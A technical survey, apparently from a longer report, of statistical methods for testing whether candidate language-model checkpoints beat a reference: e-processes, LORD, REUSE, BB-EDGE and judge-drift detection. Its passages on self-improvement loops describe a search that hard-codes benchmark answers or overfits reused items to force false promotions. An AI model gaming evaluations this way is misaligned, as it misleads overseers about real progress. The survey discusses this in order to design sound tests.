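A testing procedure is online if it must give each verdict before the later hypotheses are known. Fischer and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* that the best online procedures must use e-processes, at least implicitly.

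In closed testing, the combinations of hypotheses that the team must reject can keep growing as candidates arrive. For example, a combination of the first, fourth and seventh candidates may gain the twelfth next month. To keep earlier verdicts intact, a rejected combination must stay rejected when a later candidate joins. So if all the candidates in a growing combination are tied with the reference, the chance of ever rejecting it must be at most 5%, however many join. This is the definition of an anytime-valid test, with candidates instead of items arriving one by one.

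Every anytime-valid test contains an e-process. It is the probability, given the results so far, that the test will ever reject, divided by the same probability at the start. This ratio starts at 1 and stays at 1 on average under the null hypothesis. When the test rejects, the probability becomes 1, so the ratio is at least 1/α. In the adaptive design with two halves, dividing the conditional error by 0.5% gave an e-value in the same way.

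The theorem covers procedures that are coherent, meaning that their conclusions about different groups of hypotheses are consistent, and admissible, meaning that no other procedure is at least as good everywhere and sometimes better. P-values remain valid, and a team can still build an online procedure from them, but that procedure contains an e-process, and using the e-process directly does at least as well.

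Fischer and Ramdas also give a practical method, SeqE-Guard, which counts how many null hypotheses are false. It multiplies the e-values as they arrive. Whenever the product reaches 20, it raises the count by one and removes the largest e-value from the product. Suppose five candidates have e-values of 5, 4, 0.8, 0.5 and 14. After the second candidate, the product is 20, so at least one of the first two is better than the reference. The method then removes the 5. After the fifth candidate, the product is 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 14 = 22.4, so at least two of the five are better than the reference. No single e-value reaches 20, and neither e-Bonferroni nor e-BH would declare any winner.

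The count doesn't identify the better candidates. To declare the fifth one better, the team would have to multiply its e-value of 14 by the two e-values below 1, which gives only 5.6. Like other products of e-values, this one can become tiny when tied candidates have little wealth left, and it usually requires new items for each candidate. The team could use SeqE-Guard to find out whether a month of training had produced any progress, but not to choose which checkpoint to deploy.

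### Recovering alpha after a win

If the shares only shrink, candidates late in a long series get almost nothing. *A framework for Multi-A(rmed)/B(andit) testing with online FDR control* (Yang, Ramdas and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by limiting the proportion of winners that are false, instead of the chance of any false winner.

They consider an unlimited series of experiments, each with a control and several alternatives. In each one, a bandit algorithm samples mostly from the options that could still be the best, and an always-valid p-value lets the analyst stop at any time. The null hypothesis is that no alternative beats the control by more than a chosen margin. If the experiment rejects it, the alternative that looks best is selected and can serve as the next control. The team could treat each batch of checkpoints as one experiment.

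A procedure called LORD sets the level for each experiment. It starts with part of alpha as a budget, spends a little on every experiment, and adds to the budget after each win. The level depends on the budget at the latest win and the number of experiments since. Suppose alpha is 0.05, the initial budget is half of that, and the team uses the spending sequence from the paper's simulations. The first experiment gets a level of about 0.12%. After 99 experiments without a win, the hundredth would get only 0.0009%, but if the ninety-ninth had produced a winner, the hundredth would get at least 0.12%. With one candidate per experiment, that win would lower the hundredth experiment's wealth threshold from about 106,000 to at most 825, and a candidate like A would need about 960 fewer items.

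Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the modified FDR, which is the expected number of false winners divided by one plus the expected number of winners. A variant of LORD limits the ordinary FDR. They simulated 500 experiments, each with a maximum number of samples. Giving the kth experiment a share of alpha proportional to 1/k² produced hardly any winners, and testing every experiment at the full alpha did not control the error rate. LORD controlled it and kept reasonable power.

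Like other limits on the FDR, this one suits a long series of cheap replacements better than a few expensive ones.

### Comparing a late candidate with old results

Clinical trials face the same problem when a new drug becomes available while a trial is running. STAMPEDE, a trial in men with high-risk prostate cancer, began recruiting in late 2005 with five experimental treatments and one control group. From November 2011 it added five more treatments. It compares each new treatment only with control patients who joined during the same period (Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues, 2019, *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials*). Greenstreet and colleagues use the same rule in their design with planned looks. Patients and standard care can change over several years, and in a comparison with older controls those changes would look like an effect of the drug.

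Suppose a checkpoint arrives after the reference has answered 1,000 items. The team would make the same mistake if it ran only the checkpoint on new items and compared its average with the reference's average on the old ones. If the new items were three percentage points easier, a checkpoint equal to the reference would look three points better, and further testing would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. Running both models on the new items avoids this and keeps the benefit of pairing.

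A late checkpoint, unlike a patient who joins a trial late, can still be tested on the earlier items. If it answers the same 1,000 items, the team can pair its answers with the reference's stored ones and needs to generate only the checkpoint's answers. This is valid if neither the checkpoint nor the decision to test it depended on results from those items, and if the team does not use the stored answers to choose its betting fractions. If the reference is a recent winner, its luck on those items will make it harder to beat.

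Comparisons that share control results are correlated, but when each one starts has little effect on the FWER. With equal group sizes, the correlation between two comparisons is half the fraction of control patients they share. For two comparisons, each tested at a one-sided level of 2.5%, the FWER is 4.9% if they share no controls and about 4.5% if they share all of them. Choodari-Oskooei and colleagues conclude that the number of comparisons matters more than when each one starts.

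### When earlier results shape the next candidate

The guarantees so far require the team to choose each candidate without using its results on the test items. Self-improving systems often break this requirement. For example, a language model might rewrite its own instructions, score several versions on a small benchmark, keep the best one, and use the results to write the next versions.

If a team picks the best-looking version and tests it on the same items, it must still account for all the versions it compared. Suppose four rewrites are exactly as good as the current instructions. The team picks the one that did best and applies a threshold of 20 to its wealth on those same items. The chosen rewrite has up to a 20% chance of passing by luck, so the team still needs e-Bonferroni's threshold of 80. Alternatively, it can choose the best rewrite on one set of items and test it on another,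 where a threshold of 20 is enough.

Reusing items in later rounds causes a different problem, which raising the threshold to account for four rewrites doesn't solve. A bet is fair only if the candidate's author didn't know the outcome of the next item. If a rewrite only adds the answers to eight benchmark questions that the current version gets wrong, it wins eight discordant items and loses none. With a betting fraction of 0.5, its wealth reaches 1.5⁸ ≈ 26. The rewrite would pass the threshold without being better on any other question.

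A search can overfit the benchmark even without seeing the questions. Suppose it collects 16 unrelated changes that have no real effect but each scored a z of 1 on the benchmark by chance. When they are applied together, the chance gains add up while the noise grows only with the square root of the number of changes, so the combined z is about 4. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction of this kind to prove that a search can eventually force a false promotion if the threshold rises too slowly with the number of promotions, even when the search learns only which changes the test accepted.

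### REUSE

Sun and colleagues propose REUSE, a method that keeps a guarantee while using one fixed evaluation set throughout the search. The evaluation set must be independent of everything that shapes the search at the start. The search can use only one piece of information from that set, which is the candidate the test promoted, if any. Scores and results on individual items must be withheld from it. The search can use separate development data freely.

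Under these conditions, the evaluation set can influence the next candidates only through the list of past decisions. For a given list, the search would have produced the same candidates whatever the evaluation set contained. An ordinary test is valid for each of those candidates, so REUSE corrects for all the candidates that could have appeared under any list.

Suppose each round has K candidates, and p promotions have occurred before round t. The number of possible lists, H, is the number of ways to choose p of the t − 1 earlier rounds, multiplied by K^p for the candidate promoted in each. REUSE gives each comparison an error allowance of

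α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × H × K].

It uses half of this allowance for an exact McNemar test against the current system and half for a lower bound on the improvement. The allowances add up to at most alpha across all rounds and all possible lists, so with 95% probability, every promoted system is a real improvement on the one it replaced.

The allowance can shrink very quickly. With eight candidates per round and three promotions so far, about 80 million lists are possible by round 100, and a candidate needs a z of about 8.1. If a quarter of 2,000 items are discordant, that means a lead of about nine percentage points. Submitting fewer candidates greatly lowers the required z. If the search uses development data to choose one candidate for each test, the required z is 2.5 for the first test and 4.3 for the fifth if there have been three promotions by then.

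In the experiment, a small language model proposed changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each search lasted 200 rounds with up to eight proposals per round, and the researchers ran 30 searches with each rule. They called a promotion false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples.

| Rule for promoting a change | False promotions, 2,000 items | Final gain | False promotions, 10,000 items | Final gain |
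|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of eight, if it scores higher | 75 of 390 | 7.0 points | 71 | 7.2 points |
| Elite (builds on one of the four best so far) | 89 of 429 | 6.7 points | 59 | 6.9 points |
| McNemar test at 5% for each candidate | 4 of 193 | 6.5 points | 3 | 7.2 points |
| McNemar test at 5% divided by 1,600 | 0 of 38 | 2.4 points | 0 | 6.9 points |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.0 points | 0 | 7.2 points |

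The paper presents the 5% McNemar test as a stand-in for ZayxShawn's betting rule, but the McNemar test is a fixed-sample test, so these figures don't show how the betting rule would have performed.

The table also doesn't isolate the benefit of counting possible lists. Only REUSE hid the evaluation scores from the search, and only REUSE screened changes on 20,000 development examples before submitting them. In ten further runs with 2,000 evaluation items, it used the evaluation set only about four times per run. A variant that tested one candidate in every round also made no false promotions, but it made only about one promotion per run, compared with 3.2 for the standard version. Dividing by 1,600, a much simpler rule, also led to no false promotions, even though the search had access to all its scores. Much of REUSE's advantage over that rule probably comes from screening, which a team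 with few spare items could not do.

A separate check shows that the final test is still useful when screening is weak. With only 500 development examples and a lower bar for submission, REUSE rejected all nine submitted candidates that were no better than the current system, and none of its 47 promotions were false. Without the final test, the same search made six false promotions in ten runs.

### Judging a rule by its results on new items

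Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, argue that choosing the best of several candidates and reusing items both invalidate the error rates of ordinary tests, including ZayxShawn's betting rule. They therefore judge each rule by how much its decisions improve accuracy on 600 items that the loop never uses.

In the main study, small language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and greedy acceptance kept the best version whenever it scored higher than the current one. With a reused set of 16 items, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task with 16 reused items, a banking task, the score on those items rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the separate items fell slightly.

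Hu and Tang first tested single decisions, drawing new items for each, to compare the rules fairly. The table gives the average change in accuracy per decision, in percentage points. The pilot-based rule uses results from an earlier run to estimate how good a typical rewrite is, and accepts a rewrite only if its expected true gain is positive.

| Rule | 16 items | 32 items | 64 items | 128 items |
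|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy acceptance | −0.47 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| ZayxShawn's betting rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| McNemar test at 5% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Pilot-based rule | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Always choosing correctly | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.61 |

With 16 items, greedy acceptance made results worse on average. ZayxShawn's rule avoided this loss, but mainly because it accepted almost no rewrites. Its fixed stake of one half means it can accept a rewrite only if the rewrite has at least eight more wins than losses, which rarely happens with 16 items. With 128 items, the rule gained slightly less on average than greedy acceptance, but the uncertainty was much larger than the difference.

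The advantages of the stricter rules did not carry over to whole runs on reused items. On TREC, a question-classification task, greedy acceptance with 16 items gained about 14 points with each of two models. The 5% McNemar test accepted only three changes in 16 runs, so it gained just 6.3 points with one model and 1.8 with the other. Across four settings, the pilot-based rule finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance. Choosing a rewrite on half the items and confirming it on the other half finished 1.6 points behind. Neither overall difference was statistically significant.

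Hu and Tang did not test ZayxShawn's rule in whole runs. In small exploratory runs, they tried an e-process with an adjustable stake, which accepted no changes on TREC with 16 items. With 64 items, it gained 16.0 points, and none of its three accepted changes was harmful. Greedy acceptance gained 17.8 points, but 2 of its 13 accepted changes were harmful.

Reusing items may prevent some of the mistakes that greedy acceptance makes. Once a version that scored well by luck becomes the reference, its inflated score is hard to beat, so the loop accepts fewer changes. This can also block real improvements. In one exploratory comparison on TREC, with three runs per method, drawing new items for every round raised the number of accepted changes from 16 to 33 and the share that were harmful from 25% to 39%, though the difference in harmful shares was not significant. The final gain fell from 21.3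 points to 14.4.

### A guarantee or a higher final score

Sun and colleagues, like Hu and Tang, hold that an ordinary test loses its guarantee when a search reuses the test items. Their remedies differ partly because they had different amounts of data. REUSE had at least 2,000 evaluation items, while most of Hu and Tang's loops had between 16 and 256. With 16 items, no candidate could pass REUSE's fifth test after three promotions, because even 16 wins and no losses would give a p-value slightly above the allowed level.

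REUSE's final accuracy was no better than that of a simpler rule, which promoted the best of eight proposals. Both gained about 7.0 points with 2,000 items, even though 19% of the simpler rule's promotions were false. The worst false promotion lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, and later improvements made up for these mistakes. This supports Hu and Tang's view that preventing false promotions does not by itself produce a better final system.

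REUSE reached the same accuracy with about three replacements per run instead of 13. The extra ten hardly matter if an automated loop can replace its instructions without extra work, but each replacement may take the team weeks of engineering. A rule that avoids useless replacements is therefore worth having even if the final model is no more accurate.

A loop's progress can still be reported honestly without such a rule. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 items not used for selection. For loops with 16 selection items, this removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still larger than A's whole advantage, and they estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

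## What the guarantee assumes about items, repeated runs and judges

A 5% error limit applies only to the claim the test was built for. "Better than the reference model" can mean that a candidate scored higher on one finished benchmark, that it would score higher across a population of similar items, or that it would score higher on average if the models answered the same benchmark many times. Testing each claim requires a different source of randomness.

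| Claim about the candidate | What must be random | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| It scored higher on this benchmark | The order of the items | Whether a new run or new items would give the same result |
| It would score higher on similar items | The choice of items | Whether the items resemble the team's real tasks |
| It would score higher on average over repeated runs of this benchmark | The models' answers, independently in each run | Whether the lead extends to other items |

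In the imagined run of 1,000 items, candidate C won 118 and lost 86. If those items are the whole benchmark, C certainly scored 3.2 points higher on it than the reference model. The same results are only weak evidence about how the two models compare on other, similar items, where they are in fact tied. Whether C would lead again on the same 1,000 items depends on how much the answers vary between runs. If each model repeats its answers on every run, C will lead by 32 items every time. If both models have the same chance of being right on each item, C's lead was luck, and the next run is as likely to favour the reference model as C.

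Repeating a small benchmark can create the opposite problem. Suppose a candidate wins 12 of 100 items, loses 6, and gets the same results in all 20 runs. The team knows the candidate is six points better on those 100 items. But if it treats the 2,000 results as 2,000 different items, a betting fraction of 0.2 produces a wealth of about 24 million. Counting each of the 18 discordant items once gives only 2.3.

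### Items in file order

Benchmark files often group items by subject or difficulty. Suppose a file has 500 mathematics questions followed by 500 law questions. A candidate beats the reference on 15% of the mathematics questions and loses to it on 5%, and these figures are reversed for the law questions, so the two models are tied overall. If the team tests the items in file order, the candidate's wealth reaches 200 after about 330 items on average, before the first law question. The offset for a finite benchmark makes this happen slightly sooner, because it assumes that the remaining items are a random selection.

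Shuffling the items solves this problem. Khosravi and Huo have the evaluator draw one random order before testing, record the random seed, and use that order for every model. The order must not change in response to the results. If the evaluator switched to law questions whenever a candidate did badly at mathematics, the next item would no longer be a random draw, and the bet might not be fair.

### Dialogue turns and agent steps

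The turns of a dialogue are not separate items, because a mistake in the first answer can spoil the rest. Suppose each dialogue has five turns, and the model that wins the first turn always wins the other four. A bettor who bets a fraction 0.2 of their current wealth on the candidate at every turn multiplies their wealth by 1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49 if the candidate wins the dialogue and by 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 if it loses. For a tied candidate these outcomes are equally likely, so expected wealth grows by 41% with every discordant dialogue.

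The bet is fair again if the team treats the whole dialogue as one item and uses the average score over its turns. The bet then multiplies wealth by 1.2 or 0.8, which average to 1. The same applies to the steps of an agent's task and to several questions about one passage.

### BB-EDGE

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary from run to run. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten models 20 times on GSM8K, the benchmark of math word problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the models ranked differently than they did by average score over all the runs. Their method, BB-EDGE, tests which models have the higher expected score on a fixed benchmark.

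In each complete run, every model answers every item. The team divides the benchmark into blocks beforehand, so that items which may affect each other are in the same block. A block can be a single question or a whole dialogue. For each pair of models, the method places one bet per block and updates the wealth after the run. With a required margin of zero, the logarithm of wealth changes by the sum over all blocks of

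λₘDₘ/2 − ψ(λₘ)(Dₘ − D̂ₘ)²/4, where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ.

Here Dₘ is the average paired difference in block m, λₘ is the stake on that block, and D̂ₘ is a prediction of Dₘ from earlier runs. The first term is the gain or loss on the bet, and the second is a penalty that grows with the prediction error.

The predictions help when models have stable strengths on different items. Suppose that in every run, only the candidate gets one item right and only the reference gets another right. A plain bettor with a betting fraction of 0.2 loses 4% of its wealth on these two items each time. In BB-EDGE, the gain and the loss cancel, and the charge shrinks as the predictions improve.

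BB-EDGE then applies e-Holm to all ordered pairs of models, of which there are 90 for ten models. The team may check the results after each complete run but not partway through one, because the items tested so far may favour one model.

#### Why stakes must be proportional to block size

The null hypothesis limits only the candidate's average advantage across the whole benchmark, so a tied candidate may be better on some blocks if it is worse on others.

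Suppose a benchmark has one dialogue with three turns and one with a single turn. The candidate's expected difference is −0.1 per turn in the long dialogue and +0.3 in the short one, so the differences sum to zero over the four turns. If the bettor stakes the same amount on each dialogue, the expected gain is proportional to −0.1 + 0.3 = 0.2, so a tied candidate tends to gain wealth. If the stake on the long dialogue is three times as large, the expected gain is proportional to 3 × (−0.1) + 0.3 = 0.

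Gao and colleagues prove that only proportional stakes prevent such gains for every pattern of advantages. If any block gets more than its share, a tied candidate that is strong on that block and weak elsewhere will gain. The team therefore can't move its stakes towards items where a candidate has done well. It can still raise or lower all the stakes together between runs.

#### False winners in simulations

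Gao and colleagues simulated ten models in five tied pairs, with 100 items and up to 100 complete runs. They compared BB-EDGE with seven other methods, two of which show most clearly what can go wrong. An adaptation of SERPANT, the ranking method for human preferences, updated its evidence after every item. The other method repeated ordinary t-tests with Holm's correction after every run. The table shows the share of 500 simulated evaluations with at least one false verdict. The limit was 5%.

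| Setting | Item-by-item method | Repeated t-tests | BB-EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent items, no opposite advantages | 0.6% | 24.8% | 0% |
| Dependence within blocks of five items | 38.6% | 23.6% | 0% |
| Opposite advantages on different items | 57.4% | 30.2% | 0% |
| Both | 89.6% | 21.2% | 0% |

SERPANT assumes a stream of independent, similar items, so these figures don't show a fault in the method itself. In the simulation with opposite advantages, one model of each tied pair was stronger on the first half of the benchmark and the other on the second half, and the item-by-item method went through the items in the same order every time, which caused the same problem as in the mathematics-and-law example. When Gao and colleagues checked the results only after complete runs, the method still exceeded its limit if items within a block were dependent.

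A plain bet is also valid if the items are independent, the team checks the results only after complete runs, and the bettor stakes the same fixed fraction on every item. Opposite advantages of d on two items multiply expected wealth by (1 + λd)(1 − λd), which is at most 1. A team that wants to check the results after every item can instead draw each item at random from the whole benchmark, allowing repeats, and have all the models answer it afresh. The expected difference on each draw is then the benchmark average, whatever happened before.

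#### Results on four benchmarks

Gao and colleagues tested ten open models, most with seven to nine billion parameters. The table shows how many complete runs BB-EDGE needed to confirm which four models were best, and how many of the 45 pairs it had put in order after 20 runs.

| Benchmark | Scored items | Blocks | Runs to confirm the top four | Pairs in order after 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
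| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | Single questions | 1 | 45 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Single questions | 2 | 42 |
| MT-Bench | 160 | Dialogues of two turns | 5 | 42 |
| ACEBench | 223 | Dialogues with two or three scored steps | 4 | 42 |

On GSM8K, BB-EDGE had ordered 41 pairs after two runs, or about 26,400 answers. The fastest of the other methods with a valid guarantee needed six runs to do the same. BB-EDGE confirmed even Granite-4.1-8B's 0.7-point lead over Phi-4, but only on these 1,319 problems, and repeating them can't show whether the lead extends to new ones.

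To check for false verdicts on real data, the researchers split each model's 20 runs into two groups of ten and compared the groups as if they were different models. Both groups came from the same model, so any verdict was false. The item-by-item method produced more false verdicts than BB-EDGE did.

#### When independence is in doubt

BB-EDGE assumes that complete runs are independent of each other and that blocks are independent within a run. Gao and colleagues stress that nobody can verify this from the scores alone. Using different random seeds isn't enough if the runs share a cache or if the provider's system carries something over from one request to the next. The researchers sent every block as a separate request. They also checked whether average scores varied more between runs than expected if blocks were independent, and found no significant sign of dependence.

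If blocks may affect each other, the team can treat the complete run as a single block. This allows any dependence within a run, but it is very slow because the method places only one bet per run, on a small average difference. Even a lead of 14 points raises wealth by at most about 7% per run. On GSM8K, this version had ordered only 24 pairs after 100 runs.

### One old run or a published average

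The team may want to save money by reusing one stored run of the reference model. That is enough for a claim about the recorded answers on a finished benchmark, but it can be misleading for a claim about expected performance. A single model's scores on ACEBench had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 3.9 points from run to run. If the stored run was one point below the reference's average, an equally good candidate will look one point better on average, however many times the team runs the candidate.

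BB-EDGE can add a new model without rerunning the old ones if enough of their runs are stored. It pairs the new model's first run with the first stored run, its second with the second, and so on. As with any candidate added late, the new comparisons need their own share of alpha, and the stored results must not have influenced the decision to add the model.

A published average is even less useful. Without scores for each item, the team can't calculate paired differences. The average may also come from different prompts or settings, and it has its own random error. If the reference is right on 70% of similar items, an average over 1,000 of them has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The published figure is too low about half the time. When it is, an equally good candidate's true accuracy exceeds it, so a test with no deadline will eventually declare the candidate better. That makes the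 chance of a false winner about one half instead of 5%. If the figure is 1.4 points too low, the test takes about 6,000 items on average to reach this false result.

### When the judge changes

Many open-ended tasks have no answer key, so another language model scores the answers. Suppose this judge scores the reference model's answers in May and a candidate's in June. If an update in between raises the judge's scores by five points, a candidate that is actually tied with the reference model will look as good as A.

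The team can avoid this by having the same version of the judge score both models' answers. A shift that affects both scores equally then cancels in the paired difference, but a change in which qualities the judge rewards does not. For example, if a new version gives more credit for length, the model with the longer answers gains.

Li (2026) studies a related problem in *Who Drifted*. When a company uses a judge to monitor its product and the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Li's method distinguishes between the two with anchor items, which are fixed answers that people have already rated.

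In the main experiments, the current judge rescored one of 200 anchors, chosen at random, after every fifth product item. The method compares the judge's score with the anchor's human rating and bets that the average gap has changed since monitoring began. It makes one bet in each direction for each quality the judge rates. Five qualities give ten bets, so with an alpha of 0.1 the threshold is 10/0.1 = 100. A separate e-process tests for a fall in the product's scores.

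A change in the product can't affect the anchors, because their answers and human ratings are fixed. If the judge is unchanged, the anchors have at most a 10% chance of ever triggering an alarm.

A stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, so the product alarm may come first. The method therefore waits for a set number of items, called the guard window. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm or within this window after it, and to the product otherwise.

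Li tested two real changes to the judge on human-rated assistant answers (HelpSteer2) and summaries (TL;DR). One replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more generous. The other kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but gave it a stricter prompt. The guard window was 300 items.

| Change | Data | Blamed on the judge | Blamed on the product | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model | HelpSteer2 | 60 of 60 | 0 | 0 |
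| New model | TL;DR | 50 of 60 | 0 | 10 |
| Stricter prompt | HelpSteer2 | 110 of 120 | 10 | 0 |
| Stricter prompt | TL;DR | 120 of 120 | 0 | 0 |

The stricter prompt is the harder test because the product monitor detects only falling scores, which a more generous judge would hardly produce. In half the runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also become worse. The method is designed to attribute the change to the judge in such cases, because the product's scores can't be trusted until the judge has been checked.

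The method needs enough anchors to detect a change in the judge before the product alarm leads to the wrong conclusion. With only 50 anchors, one rescored after every 20 items, and a guard window of 50 items, it wrongly attributed an artificial change in the judge to the product in 98 of 120 runs on HelpSteer2 and 112 of 120 on TL;DR. Checking the anchors with an ordinary z-test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of HelpSteer2 runs in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the e-process.

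Li treats the judge's original scores on the anchors as an exact baseline, which is correct if an unchanged judge always repeats its scores. If its scores vary, the baseline has the same weakness as one old run of the reference model, and the team should average several scorings. The human ratings can also become outdated if standards change. Because the method pools anchors from all topics, it may miss a change in the judge that affects only one topic, such as code.

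The team can use anchors in the same way while it tests its ten candidates. If the anchors trigger an alarm, the team can rescore all the stored answers with one version of the judge. Anchors detect a change in the judge, but they don't make its scores a good measure of quality. On MT-Bench, BB-EDGE's verdicts are about the scores given by one judge, MiniMax-M3, and Gao and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover that judge's reliability.

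### Contaminated or poorly chosen items

Khosravi and Huo also exclude contamination and transfer to other tasks from their guarantee. A benchmark is contaminated if a model has seen its questions or answers during training. A candidate that has seen them can beat the reference by remembering answers, and an e-process will correctly show that it scores higher on that benchmark. More testing on the same items only strengthens this conclusion.

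The same is true of items that don't match the team's work. If the product mostly answers billing questions and the benchmark contains school mathematics, a candidate can be a true winner on the benchmark and still make the product worse. Lowering alpha from 0.05 to 0.01 doesn't reduce either risk. The team has to address both risks when it chooses the items, for example by writing new questions based on real customer requests and keeping them private.

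## How much testing is saved, and what is given up

Once the team has chosen suitable items, it can compare designs by how many answers each one needs. Every design in the table below limits the FWER to 5% and has an 80% chance of declaring candidate A better by its last item. The figures are approximate and assume that the team guessed A's advantage correctly when it set the sample sizes, used the best betting fraction for each candidate, and stopped testing a candidate once it had been declared better.

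| | Fixed sample with Bonferroni | O'Brien–Fleming, five looks | Pocock, five looks | e-Bonferroni, limit of 1,500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average items for B | 1,156 | 475 | 300 | 160 |
| Average items for A | 1,156 | 980 | 950 | 950 |
| Items for each tied candidate | 1,156 | 1,175 | 1,375 | 1,500 |
| Total answers, including the reference | 12,700 | 12,000 | 13,600 | 14,600 |
| When the team may look | Once | At five planned looks | At five planned looks | After any item |
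| Can testing continue past the limit? | No | No | No | Yes |

Early stopping saves the most on B, because B's advantage is three times the one the team planned for. A fixed sample large enough for A is nearly seven times as large as B needs. Early stopping saves little on the tied candidates, because they almost never pass. They and the reference model therefore run to the limit and account for 13,500 of e-Bonferroni's 14,600 answers. Without a limit, testing of the tied candidates could continue indefinitely, and A would take about 1,050 items on average.

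With eight ties among ten candidates, e-Bonferroni therefore needs more answers than the fixed sample unless the team also stops testing weak candidates. The earlier rule, which drops a candidate when its wealth falls to 0.1, cuts the total to about 6,800 answers, with up to a 10% chance of dropping A. If all ten candidates were as good as B, e-Bonferroni would need fewer than 2,000 answers even without that rule.

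*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 papers on cheaper evaluation and also concluded that the savings depend on how hard the models are to tell apart, since close models may need almost the full benchmark. It also notes that testing in stages can take longer. A team can run a fixed sample all at once, but to stop early it has to wait for results before requesting more. Checking after every 100 items is a reasonable compromise, and adds only about 50 items to a typical winner's test.

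### An average is not a guarantee of power

E-Bonferroni's average of 1,050 items for A is not directly comparable with the fixed sample's 1,156. After 1,156 items, the fixed test has declared A better in 80% of runs, while e-Bonferroni has done so in about two-thirds with the best betting fraction and about half with the five default fractions. At that point, A needs a lead of about 44 items to pass the fixed test and about 55 to pass e-Bonferroni with the best fraction.

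The stopping times also vary widely. With the best fraction and no limit, about half of A's runs finish within 900 items, but one in ten takes more than 1,900. For a team with a firm deadline, a method's chance of finishing in time therefore matters more than its average stopping time.

E-Bonferroni requires more evidence than the fixed test, but it lets the team continue testing. Suppose a candidate has only half of A's advantage. The fixed test has a 19% chance of detecting it, and if the test fails, the team can't simply add items and test again. E-Bonferroni would need about 4,200 items on average with the best fraction for this candidate, but the team could decide during testing whether such a small gain was worth pursuing.

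### One planned look halfway through a benchmark

Khosravi and Huo compared anytime-valid methods with fixed-sample methods at looks planned in advance, where both are valid. For the 20 highest-scoring models on each of six benchmarks, they measured the share of true differences each method had established. After a quarter of a benchmark, that share was up to eight percentage points higher for the fixed-sample methods.

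Halfway through testing, the betting method had lost most of its lead. It had established 50% of the true differences on MMLU, compared with 49% for Romano–Wolf, the strongest fixed-sample method. It was one percentage point ahead on WinoGrande, level on three benchmarks, and four points behind on TruthfulQA.

After that, the betting method established more differences than the fixed-sample methods. Khosravi and Huo warn against reading this as greater power, because the offset in their bets uses the benchmark's finite size, which the fixed-sample methods don't take into account. At the end of MMLU, when every model's exact score was known, the fixed-sample methods had still established only 55% to 58% of the differences.

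A fixed-sample test can use the same information. Halfway through a benchmark, the usual correction for a finite population reduces the standard error by 29%. The fixed-sample methods in this comparison did not apply it, so even the halfway result probably understates how much is given up for anytime validity.

Khosravi and Huo's simulation with an unlimited supply of items avoids this problem. After 2,000 items, Holm's correction had established an average of 12.98 of 13 true differences, and the betting method 12.79. When some models were very close, the averages were 11.97 and 11.62 of 15. But by then both methods had found nearly everything they could, so these results don't show how much the methods differed earlier in the test.

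### Using a known limit on the number of trials

A team with a known deadline can use the error allowance that an anytime-valid test reserves for later looks.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) does this for robot policies, where each trial takes a person's time. Its method, STEP, compares two policies by whether each trial succeeds or fails. The evaluator sets a maximum number of trials per policy, and STEP divides alpha equally among them. With a maximum of 500 and an alpha of 0.05, each trial adds 0.0001 to the error allowance.

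Before testing, a computer calculates how likely each pair of success counts would be if the policies were equally good. For each number of trials, it then labels as many pairs "wins" as it can without exceeding the allowance so far. This is a group-sequential test that checks the results after every trial and uses exact probabilities instead of a normal approximation.

The table shows the number of trials per policy that STEP and an anytime-valid test needed in some of the comparisons. Alpha was 0.05 for the first four rows, which used real robots, and 0.01 for the last two, which used simulated tasks.

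| Task | Success rates | Maximum trials | Anytime-valid test | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 50 | 7 | 8 |
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 500 | 7 | 13 |
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 50 | 20 | 19 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 59% and 68% | 100 | Undecided | Undecided |
| Putting an eggplant in a basket | 40% and 56% | 500 | 192 | 131 |
| Stacking a cube | 0% and 3% | 500 | 329 | 225 |

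STEP needed 32% fewer trials in the last two comparisons, which were the hardest to settle. In the spill comparison, where the gap was large, it was slightly slower than the anytime-valid test, and slower still when its maximum number of trials was set much higher than necessary. Its error allowance also runs out at that maximum, so an evaluator who reaches trial 500 without a verdict can't continue the same test.

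No method could settle the carrot comparison. If 59% and 68% were the true success rates, STEP would need to be allowed up to about 500 trials per policy to detect the difference reliably, while robotics studies typically run 10 to 60.

#### Graded scores

*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method, N-SCORE, that handles graded scores. It uses the same kind of bet as the team's method and adjusts the stake based on how the scores have varied so far.

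They reanalysed a study of ten tasks, five in simulation and five on real robots, in which the evaluators had also given partial credit for completed steps. The table shows the total number of trials for both policies. A comparison without a verdict counts as using all its planned trials.

| | Planned trials | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit | Older betting test, partial credit |
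|---|---|---|---|---|---|
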